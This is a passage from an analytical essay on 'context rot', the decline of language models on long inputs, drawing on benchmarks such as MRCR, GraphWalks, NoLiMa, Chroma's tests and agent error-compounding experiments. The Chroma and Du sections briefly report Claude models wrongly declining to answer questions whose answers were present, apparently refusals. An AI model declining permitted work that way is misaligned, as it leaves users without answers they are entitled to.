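Google introduced MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), a harder retrieval test, and OpenAI later published an open version. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user requests many short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. A miniature version might contain three poems about tapirs, interspersed with a story about lighthouses and a letter about frogs. The model would then have to reproduce the second tapir poem and put a random string of characters in front of it.

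The other tapir poems are close rivals in the sense relevant to the theory of attention, because they have the same subject and answer the same request. The model can identify the one to copy only by its position among them. The hardest version of the test has eight identical requests.

Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* explains that a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matches the correct text, and gives 0 if the random string is missing. A model that copied one of the eight candidates at random would therefore average at least 12.5%, and more if the texts happened to resemble each other. With two candidates, it would average at least 50%.

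On the two-candidate version at 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives an average of 52.8% across nine models, hardly better than picking one of the two at random. GPT-5 scored highest, at 95.2%, which leaves little room for improvement on this version at that length, though the eight-candidate version still has plenty.

### GraphWalks

OpenAI introduced GraphWalks in 2025 with GPT-4.1. It fills the context with a list of one-way links between items, or nodes, that have long random names. With letters for names, a tiny version would be:

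- A → C
- B → D
- C → D
- C → E
- D → A

The model gets two kinds of question. In a "parents" question, it has to find the nodes that link directly to a given node, so the parents of D are B and C. In a breadth-first search question, it has to find the nodes that lie a certain number of links away. Starting from A, one link leads to C, and two links lead to D and E. The model can answer a parents question with one careful pass through the list. A search question is more like an agent's work because it takes a series of lookups, each of which depends on the one before.

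The score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the right answers that the model gives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the model answers "C, D, E" when the right answer is "D, E", its precision is two thirds, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.8.

A model could give that answer because it had misread the question. The original wording did not specify whether the search should return nodes at exactly a given depth or up to it, as Anthropic noted in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic also found that the original formula scores a correct empty answer as 0, even though the correct answer to many problems is an empty list, as with the parents of B above. Anthropic corrected both problems for its own runs. Unless OpenAI did the same, its scores come from a slightly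 harsher test, and comparisons within one company are safer than comparisons between companies.

Anthropic's "1M" scores from different dates may also not be comparable. In February 2026 Anthropic used 100 problems of 256,000 tokens and 100 of about a million for each kind of question. Its "1M" scores appear to average all 200, because according to a footnote, half of the problems exceeded the million-token limit of its public service. If so, Opus 4.6's scores of 61.5 on the shorter search problems and 41.2 overall imply a score of $2 \times 41.2 - 61.5 = 20.9$ on the longer ones. The same calculation gives 6.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's later figures seem to cover only the longer problems.

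### Questions about real documents

*LongBench v2* and AA-LCR are closer to ordinary office work. *LongBench v2* consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents, collections of documents, conversations and code. Each question in AA-LCR, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs, requires combining facts from several real documents totaling about 100,000 tokens.

*LongBench v2* and AA-LCR are useful for choosing a model, but neither isolates the effect of length. *LongBench v2* uses different questions at different lengths, and the questions on longer documents may be harder, as in *CL-bench*. AA-LCR has no short version. A rising score on either could mean that models use long inputs better or that they reason better in general.

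### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

The most informative comparison is between GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports scores for both models on MRCR with eight candidates, in eight bands of input length. Retention here is relative to the shortest band.

| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.4 score | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.4 retention | GPT-5.5 retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
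| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 8,000–16,000 | 91.4 | 93.0 | 94% | 95% |
| 16,000–32,000 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 100% | 98% |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 93% | 92% |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 88% | 85% |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3 | 87.5 | 82% | 89% |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5 | 81.5 | 59% | 83% |
| 512,000–1,000,000 | 36.6 | 74.0 | 38% | 75% |

The two models score about the same up to 128,000 tokens, averaging 92.5 and 92.1 across the five bands. All of the improvement comes above that length, and the score doubles in the longest band. Greater general ability can't easily explain this, because it should also have raised scores on the shorter conversations, at least in the bands where scores were around 90 or lower. Something about GPT-5.5 made it better at long inputs in particular, as people who think context rot is temporary would expect.

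GPT-5.5 still loses a quarter of its short-input score by the end of its context window, and the smaller loss before 128,000 tokens has not shrunk.

Small gaps in this table, such as three points, could be noise, but a 37-point gap is too large to be explained that way. Both models do better at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens than at half that length, and GPT-5.5 does better at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens than in the next shorter band. Each band has its own set of conversations, and some sets are probably easier than others.

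The same scores give very different effective lengths depending on how much loss a user will accept. For each model, the next table shows the upper end of the last length band before its score first falls below the required share of its short-input score.

| Required share of short-input score | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 85% | 128,000 | 64,000 |
| 80% | 256,000 | 512,000 |
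| 75% | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |

The newer model looks worse in the second row only because GPT-5.5 retained 84.7% in one band, just below the threshold. The other rows are more informative. They show that the gap between nominal and effective context closed for some tasks and stayed the same for others. If a task can tolerate losing a quarter of the short-input score, the usable context is about four times as long as before and fills the whole window. If it requires keeping 90% of that score, the limit is still about 64,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the window.

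### Other models and the second test

The next table shows scores on MRCR with eight candidates and the GraphWalks search question for more models. Fewer companies publish short-input scores, so retention here compares the longest inputs with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Those are already long, so this measure leaves out any loss at shorter lengths. An empty cell means the sources discussed here have no score.

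| Model | MRCR, 128,000–256,000 | MRCR, about 512,000–1,000,000 | Retention | GraphWalks search, 256,000 | GraphWalks search, about 1,000,000 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | 18.5 | near chance | 44.9 | 6.3 (estimate) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 78.3 | 85% | 61.5 | 20.9 (estimate) | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 54% | 76.9 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | | | 85.9 | 68.1 | 79% |
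| Claude Mythos 5 | | | | 91.1 | 79.4 | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.0 | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 36.6 | 46% | 62.5 | 9.4 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 74.0 | 85% | 73.7 | 45.4 | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 | 24.5 | 54% | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 25.9 | | | | |

The scores for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 (the same model as Claude Fable 5, but with fewer safeguards) come from the system card Anthropic published in June 2026. The table therefore ends before GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the current Claude models, and the gap may have narrowed since.

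Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near chance on MRCR at both lengths, so it was failing the test even though its score rose with length (171% retention).

The jump from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is the largest in the table. Some of it could come from the change of model family, since Opus models are larger and more expensive than Sonnet models. But scores also rose within the Sonnet family in one generation. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5 in the longest MRCR band, which is near chance, and 65.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

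Gemini's scores show no such jump. The same article lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 25.9%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Two years after Gemini 1.5, its successors could accept a million tokens but could seldom pick out the right one of eight similar passages in them. A newer model or a large window does not guarantee the gains the other two companies made.

### When a newer model gets worse

Opus 4.7 had mixed results. Its MRCR score was 59.2, down from 91.9 for Opus 4.6, and in the longest input band the score fell from 78.3 to 32.2. On the 256,000-token GraphWalks search, however, it improved by 15 points. The Opus 4.7 scores come from OpenAI's page, which does not describe the settings used. A smaller reasoning allowance might account for some of the fall on MRCR, but that explanation would also have to account for the gain on GraphWalks.

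The two tests' scores diverged, which suggests that each depends partly on something narrower than a general ability to use long inputs, such as how much a model practised tracking the order of repeated requests. A model could lose that skill when its developer trains it for something else. The divergence is evidence against a steady decline in context rot, and also against treating a high MRCR score as proof that a model can use long inputs in general.

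Opus 4.7's result is weaker evidence that context rot is lasting. Opus 4.6, a model of the same kind, had already done the task, so the architecture did not prevent Opus 4.7 from doing it.

### The same lists with a harder question

The parents questions and search questions in GraphWalks use the same kind of list at the same two lengths, so we can also compare them to check whether the loss returns when the task is harder.

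| Model | Retention on parents question | Retention on search question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (estimate) | 24% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (estimate) | 50% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 79% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 62% |

All six models lose a larger share of their score on the harder question. This fits the view that context rot is shrinking on easy tasks but persists on difficult ones. Mythos 5 is nearly perfect on the parents question. It averaged 99.96 at 256,000 tokens, missing one node in one problem in four of its five runs, and scored 97.5 on the longer lists. A test with only that question would have made context rot look almost solved, but the same model still lost 13% of its score on the search.

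But each newer model from the same company also kept a much larger share of its score on the search question than the one before it. Mythos 5 kept a larger share on this harder question than Opus 4.8 kept on the parents question, so losses do not always return in full on harder tasks.

Some of the difference between the two questions may come from compounding. Suppose a model gets each lookup right 97.5% as often in a long list as in a shorter one. It will then get a series of five dependent lookups right 88% as often ($0.975^5 \approx 0.88$). This is only a rough illustration, because the real questions are not chains of exactly five lookups, but it shows how a loss too small to notice on one lookup can become substantial over several, without any additional mechanism. A longer list may also have more nodes in the correct answer, in which case these figures overstate the effect of length.

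### Independent measurements

The laboratories ran most of these tests on their own models. Outside scores exist for a few of the tests and are close to the laboratories' own. For its comparison with competitors, Anthropic took MRCR results from Context Arena, a site on which outside evaluators run the test. Context Arena measured GPT-5.2 at 63.9 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, while OpenAI had published 70.0. Near a million tokens, it measured Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5, and Research & Development World gives Google's own figure as 26.3. A bias of this size, about six points in one case and two in the other, could reverse the order of two closely matched models but is too small to explain a rise from 37 to 74.

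Stanford University's *HELM Long Context*, from September 2025, was an attempt to run one set of tests on models from different companies under the same conditions. According to Mai and Attia's account of it, Amazon had published needle-test and summarisation results for two of its three Nova models and no long-context results for the third. Google had used a version of MRCR for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a buyer could not have compared the two companies' models from their published results.

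The leaderboard covered ten models from five organisations. It used MRCR, two question-answering tasks from *RULER*, and two tasks about English novels, one with multiple-choice questions and one that required a plot summary. The novels' main characters had new names, so that a model could not simply recall a famous plot from its training.

The leaderboard has two limitations for tracking context rot. It tested each task only up to one maximum length, so its scores can't be used to calculate retention. The testers measured length by counting the text between spaces, so that maximum was 128,000 words, or between 160,000 and 213,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb. One of the ten models had a stated window of 10 million tokens. Each task had only 100 examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and modest differences between models on a single task could be chance.

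Artificial Analysis tests new models more regularly and includes AA-LCR in its Intelligence Index, where it was one of ten tests in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first among 74 models, with an index score of 65. That rank is not evidence about long inputs, because a model can reach the top of the index by doing well on mathematics, coding and science questions. Even the AA-LCR score alone would not show how much performance drops on long inputs, since there is no equivalent short-input score to compare it with.

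### Other explanations for the gains

Longer reasoning might have raised the scores without improving how well the models read long inputs. A model that can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering can go back over the list, copy out the relevant lines and check them. Newer models reason at length; at its highest setting, Fable 5.2 produced 275 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 72.8 million.

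Anthropic's February scores are evidence against this as the main explanation for the Claude results. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same allowance of 64,000 reasoning tokens, and the newer model did far better. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the model's MRCR score rose by 1.1 points at the shorter length and fell by 2.3 at the longer one, so beyond a certain point extra reasoning did not help. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker because, although OpenAI ran both of its models at the setting it calls "xhigh", the newer model may use more tokens at that setting.

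Training on similar problems is harder to rule out. A short program can generate any number of MRCR conversations or GraphWalks lists, and OpenAI has published examples of both. A company could therefore train a model on thousands of such problems without copying any from the test. The model would really improve at that kind of task, since it has to find the right passage, but the improvement might not carry over to a coding agent with 40 outdated copies of a file in its context.

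Gains on several dissimilar tests at once are one sign of broader improvement. Near a million tokens, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 37 points on MRCR, 36 on the GraphWalks search and 14 on the parents question. However, OpenAI maintains all these tests, so its researchers know the formats well. The Claude models also gained on several dissimilar tests from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but not from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

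Anthropic has also changed which long-context results it publishes. In February 2026 it reported both MRCR and GraphWalks. In June, two months after OpenAI had listed the low MRCR scores for Opus 4.7, the corresponding section of Anthropic's system card contained only GraphWalks, on which its models had improved every time. By September Anthropic had dropped GraphWalks too. Scores on the parents question were close to the maximum by then, but scores on the longest searches were still 20 points below it.

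The replacement was ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program's source code from the compiled program and its documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defends the choice on the grounds that the runs cover lengths up to the full million tokens and resemble practical work. Both are good reasons, and rebuilding a program is a better guide to an agent's usefulness than finding the parents of a random string. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, Fable 5 86.3% and Claude Opus 5 85.4%. But each score is an average over runs of many lengths, and longer runs probably involve larger programs. The scores therefore don't show whether the 1.3-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from better use of a long context or from better programming.

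## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the task the same

Researchers can separate the effect of length from the difficulty of a task by keeping the question and the text that answers it fixed and changing only the amount of surrounding text. Four studies between 2023 and 2025 took roughly this approach, and in all of them many models did worse as the input grew. Most of those models are now old. Some later models can combine two clearly worded facts in an input of about 200,000 tokens almost as well as in a short one. But others still struggle when the question and the answer share no words, and counting things across a long text remains hard.

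### Moving the answer around

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues published *Lost in the Middle* (not the 2025 paper of the same name, which traced the bias to training tasks). For each of 2,655 real Google queries, they gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had picked for their relevance to the question.

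With no passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory. With only the passage containing the answer, it got 88.3% right. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy depended on where that passage appeared, and in the worst positions it fell below 56.1%. Twenty passages fit into a window of 4,000 tokens, so the harm began at lengths that are short by current standards. A version of the model with a window four times as large performed almost identically on inputs that fit into both windows.

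The second task replaced natural language with 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the models had to return the partner of a given identifier. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while several other models failed most often on pairs in the middle. Stating the question both before and after the data made their lookups nearly perfect too. Because of causal masking, a model can't use a question that appears only at the end while it processes the data. Repeating the question barely changed the results on the Wikipedia passages.

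Some later tests did not find the U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the experiment with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and six positions for the answer. Models generally favoured text near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did better when the answer was in the middle than when it was at the start. A year later, Chroma tried 11 positions in its needle test and found no notable differences between them, but scores still fell as the input got longer.

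### Questions that share no words with the answer

The question in a plain needle test usually repeats words from the needle, which makes the needle much easier to find. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed most of that overlap. One of their needles reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki. Without matching words, the relevant sentence probably gets less attention relative to the rest of the text, so it takes less filler to make the model miss it.

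NoLiMa tested 12 models with stated context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of them scored less than half as high as they had on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Chroma later objected that 72.4% of the needle-question pairs require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is, so the test mixes two abilities. That criticism is fair for any single score but matters less for retention, because a model that answers correctly on a short input has already shown that it has that knowledge.

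Results from two small open models show how much the wording matters. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested them on *NOLIMA* and on a question-answering task from *RULER*, where the question and the relevant passage usually share words.

| Input length (tokens) | Qwen2.5-7B, *NOLIMA* | Qwen2.5-7B, *RULER* questions | Qwen3-4B, *NOLIMA* | Qwen3-4B, *RULER* questions |
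|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 36.7 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 85.2 |
| 8,000 | 32.9 | 82.4 | 19.4 | 80.0 |
| 16,000 | 27.2 | 80.8 | 10.3 | 77.0 |
| 32,000 | 17.2 | 77.0 | 4.0 | 75.4 |
| Retention | 47% | 89% | 13% | 88% |

Both models keep nearly 90% of their score on the *RULER* questions. On *NOLIMA* one keeps less than half and the other about an eighth. Someone who had run only the first test would conclude that these models handle 32,000 tokens fairly well. (Qwen3-4B is from a later generation but is also smaller, so the table says nothing about a trend over time.)

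The same experiments included STRING, which relabels distant tokens with shorter distances. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's *NOLIMA* score by 9.5 points at 32,000 tokens but by only 1.3 at 4,000. The larger gain at 32,000 tokens fits the explanation that models have had too little training on long distances. However, Qwen3-4B gained slightly less at 32,000 tokens than at 4,000, so this explanation does not account for every result.

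### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma varied how closely the needle matched the question. For each of two questions, it wrote eight needles, ranging from close matches to loose ones, and hid them in Paul Graham's essays or in research papers. It tested every combination at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. On short inputs, the stronger models found even the loosely matching needles. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the match was loose. The needles and questions stayed the same at every length, so loose wording alone could not explain the losses.

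The next experiment added distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle contained the answer, which was to write every week. The four distractors described a tip from a college professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered it much more than others.

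The distractors also did more damage as the input grew, even though there were never more than four. Bansal and colleagues' bound on attention depends only on the number of close rivals and the size of the lead, so it does not predict this on its own. But the bound is only an upper limit, and ordinary filler can push the relevant token's share of attention further below it. Chroma's result suggests that rivals and length worsen each other's effects. For an agent, that would mean an outdated copy of a file does more harm late in a long session than early on.

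When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to say they could not find an answer, while OpenAI's models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both count as failures in accuracy scores, but an agent that stops and asks is usually easier to correct than one that continues from a false premise.

All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences than when it left the essays and papers coherent. This is surprising, because a sentence about writing advice might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay on another topic. Chroma did not explain the effect, and its test of whether a needle is harder to find in text on the same subject gave mixed results. An agent's history is closer to coherent text than to shuffled sentences, so tests with random filler may overstate how well models perform in use.

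In a more realistic comparison, Chroma had each model answer 306 questions about long chat histories, once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with an extract of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extract. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and of planting tomato saplings, although it did. This comparison measures more than the effect of length, because a model given the extract does not have to find the relevant parts.

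In the last test, models only had to copy a sequence that repeated a word such as "apple" between 25 and 10,000 times, with one "apples" somewhere in it. All the models became less accurate as the sequence grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes broke off into unrelated text, and Qwen3-8B began to write about needing a break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the newer Claude models up to its output limit of 8,192 tokens.

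Copying is a poor test of reading because the output grows with the input. A model that copies 10,000 words has 400 times as many chances to lose its place as one that copies 25. Chroma had also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning. The result says more about how well models write long outputs than about whether they can use a long document.

Chroma's findings favour its own product, retrieval software that selects a few relevant passages so that the model doesn't have to read the rest. However, the company released its code, so others can check the design, and its main results point in the same direction as those of *NOLIMA*, which came from academic and Adobe researchers.

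### Length with nothing in it

None of these experiments shows whether a model fails to find the relevant text or finds it but fails to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two failures in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took ordinary short problems and put padding between the evidence and the question. The problems included school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). A fourth task, VarSum, listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

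In a separate run to check retrieval, the model had to recite the evidence and the question without a single wrong character. Llama-3.1-8B passed on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems padded with 30,000 tokens of essays, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2 points lower than without padding.

They then replaced the essays with blank space. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the final question, the model restated every condition and worked out that x2 is 100, but then concluded that it could not determine x3 because it lacked the value of x2.

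Finally, Du and colleagues masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The model could use only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the position numbers still placed them 30,000 tokens apart.

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
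| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Dilution cannot explain these losses, because the masked tokens received no attention. The remaining difference is distance, which suggests that the cause is the position encoding or too little training at long distances, both of which developers can address.

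Du and colleagues also tested whether distance alone explained the drop, by moving the blank space in front of the evidence so that the evidence and question were adjacent. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. They concluded that the length of the input does harm regardless of distance or distraction. But in this version the model could attend to the blank tokens again. Dilution could therefore explain this result, and distance could explain the result of the experiment that removed dilution, without a separate effect of length.

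The paper's title is also broader than its strictest evidence. Du and colleagues ran the recitation check only on Llama and Mistral, two small open models. They tested three larger commercial models with blank space alone, and the scores of two of these barely fell. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every VarSum problem. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and between 1 and 3.1 on the other two tasks. Gemini lost at most 3.9 points on any task and gained 6.2 on school mathematics.

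A Claude Sonnet model was an apparent exception, with its multiple-choice score falling from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to choose any of them. Refusals or badly formatted answers are a more likely cause than an inability to reason across blank space.

One remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from that recitation in a fresh context, which makes the task short again. This worked well for the weaker models. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, it raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7. GPT-4o had lost less, and its largest improvement on *RULER*'s question-answering tasks was four points. The method depends on the model finding the evidence, which these experiments deliberately made easy.

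### Newer models under similar treatment

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind on more recent models, with inputs of 10,000 to a million characters. A million characters is roughly 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, about a quarter of the largest common context window. The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the open model GLM-5.2, but none of the leading models of late 2026.

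For the first experiment, Banerjee and colleagues generated 66,834 unrelated one-sentence facts to use as filler. They added two facts that the model had to combine, such as a company's founder and that founder's speciality. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly in at least 98% of the 100 trials at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93% to 100% of trials at lengths up to 700,000 characters. Context rot has almost disappeared on this task at these lengths, but the task is easy because the filler shares few words with the two relevant facts.

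The second experiment reused material from *NOLIMA*. A sentence in a long stretch of fiction mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. The newer models were less reliable on this task. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for line numbers as evidence, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models answered 9 to 19 points more accurately on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. A model that gained 19 points must have been getting at least 19% of the questions wrong without that request. At those lengths, these models were missing answers that they could find when asked for evidence.

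The gain resembles the effect of reciting first, and it means that part of the loss came from how the models approached the task. GLM-5.2 improved by up to 16 points, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did not benefit. Each length had only 16 combinations of needle and position, so one changed answer moves the score for a given question type by about six points.

A variant with two needles allows a comparison between model generations. One sentence described the character, another stated the fact about the food, and the model had to cite both.

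| Model | Cited the main sentence | Cited the supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |

OpenAI's and Google's models both improved greatly from one generation to the next. The figures in the last column are harder to interpret, because a model trained on text about brandade can name its ingredients without the supporting sentence and may not cite it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could only have got Stuart's diet from the input, and it failed to cite the main sentence in more than a third of cases. These rates combine different lengths, so they show better use of the text overall but don't measure retention.

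Google's improvement on the brandade test contrasts with its results on MRCR, where the larger Gemini 3 Pro retained only about half its score. MRCR surrounds the right passage with very similar ones, whereas in the brandade test only one sentence fits the question once the model has made the connection.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared long inputs with retrieval, the alternative that Chroma sells, using questions that depended on two to four facts in different news articles. The ten best passages from a standard search system included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions and all of them for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% from such passages and 86% from about 241,000 characters of whole articles, including all the relevant ones.

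That comparison favours the long input, since the search system had to find the right articles among 609 and GPT-5 was given them. In a fairer test, both methods drew on the same 11 scientific papers. All five models tested still scored higher on answerable questions with long inputs, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, though there were only 38 such questions and the inputs were fairly short. A model can lose some accuracy to context rot and still do better than one that receives only half the facts.

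### Finding one thing and counting many

Most of these tests involve retrieval, which means finding a particular piece of information, so a model can ignore nearly all of the text. Aggregation means combining information from many parts of a text, for example by counting, so nearly everything may matter and one missed item can make the answer wrong.

In late 2026 OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, put both kinds of question to five inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The questions were about a coding session, which the models were given at different lengths. The models answered three of the four questions correctly at every length. The fourth required counting events across the session, and correct answers to it fell from 10 out of 15 at 64,000 characters to 4 out of 15 at two million.

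The samples are too small to show that retrieval is nearly solved and aggregation is not. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large between two sets of 15 answers would turn up about one time in 15. Compacting the session changed the total by only five answers in 60, which could also be chance. Stronger models might count better. The company also has a commercial interest in how its customers handle long sessions.

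Longer sessions also tend to contain more events, which can make counting harder even without context rot. If a model judges each event correctly 99% of the time and its errors do not cancel out, its chance of an exact count is $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ for 20 events and $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ for 200. Chroma raised a similar objection to GraphWalks, in which a longer input means a larger network to search. To show context rot, an experiment has to keep the number of items constant and add only other material.

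VarSum meets that condition on a small scale, because the list always has 50 variables and the answer always depends on three. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on it with 30,000 blank tokens, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to perfect at combining two facts within a million characters. The better models can therefore combine a few facts from a long input. They seem to struggle when there are many relevant items, or when they must examine all of the text to find out which items are relevant.

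OOLONG, a 2025 benchmark, tests that. A model has to judge each of many small pieces of a long text and then answer questions about the totals. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5 had no such trouble with two facts in a longer input, so the contrast between the two kinds of task is real, at least for models of that generation. But a single score at 128,000 tokens doesn't show how much of the difficulty is due to length.

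Retrieval looks solved when the target is clearly worded and the input contains nothing easily confused with it, but not in every case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still made errors on the *NOLIMA* material at lengths well inside its context window, and even GPT-5.5's performance declined on MRCR.

An agent can avoid some aggregation. If it needs to know how often an error appears in a log, it can run a search command that counts the matches, and the length of the log hardly matters. This works when the items share a fixed label, but no search term can identify which of an agent's 60 earlier edits relied on an assumption that later proved false.

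## Experiments on agents as their trajectories grow

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but context rot is only one possible reason. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so success would fall with length even if a model used its whole context perfectly. Experiments therefore have to separate the number of steps from the length and content of an agent's history. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 find that past failures in the history lower performance beyond the effect of length, and that search agents often stop long before their context windows are full. On a simple task, reasoning removes some of the harm from past failures. None of these experiments shows that the newest models' performance declines more slowly over a run.

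### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability $r$, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing $H$ steps is $r^H$.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Longest run with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 6 steps |
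| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Solving $r^H = s$ gives the length at which the chance of success has fallen to $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln r}$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $r$, independently of the other steps, it has an even chance of completing about $0.69/(1-r)$ steps without an error. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the run. Improving $r$ from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would make the agent's runs about ten times as long.

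This calculation assumes no context rot, since $r$ stays constant. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails almost two thirds of its 100-step tasks, however well it uses its context. Context rot would lower $r$ during the run, and even a small drop matters. If the error rate rose steadily from 0.1% to 1% over 100 steps, the chance of success would be about 58%, compared with 90% if the error rate stayed at 0.1%.

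Real agents can also recover from mistakes, for instance when a failing test reveals a bad edit. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage will run about as long before failing as one that gets 99.9% right. The formula is therefore a baseline, and it can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether $r$ stays constant. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "drive" is 40 and "alone" is −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 to 25. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

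Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the experiment were nearly perfect on the first word. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which the compounding formula does not predict.

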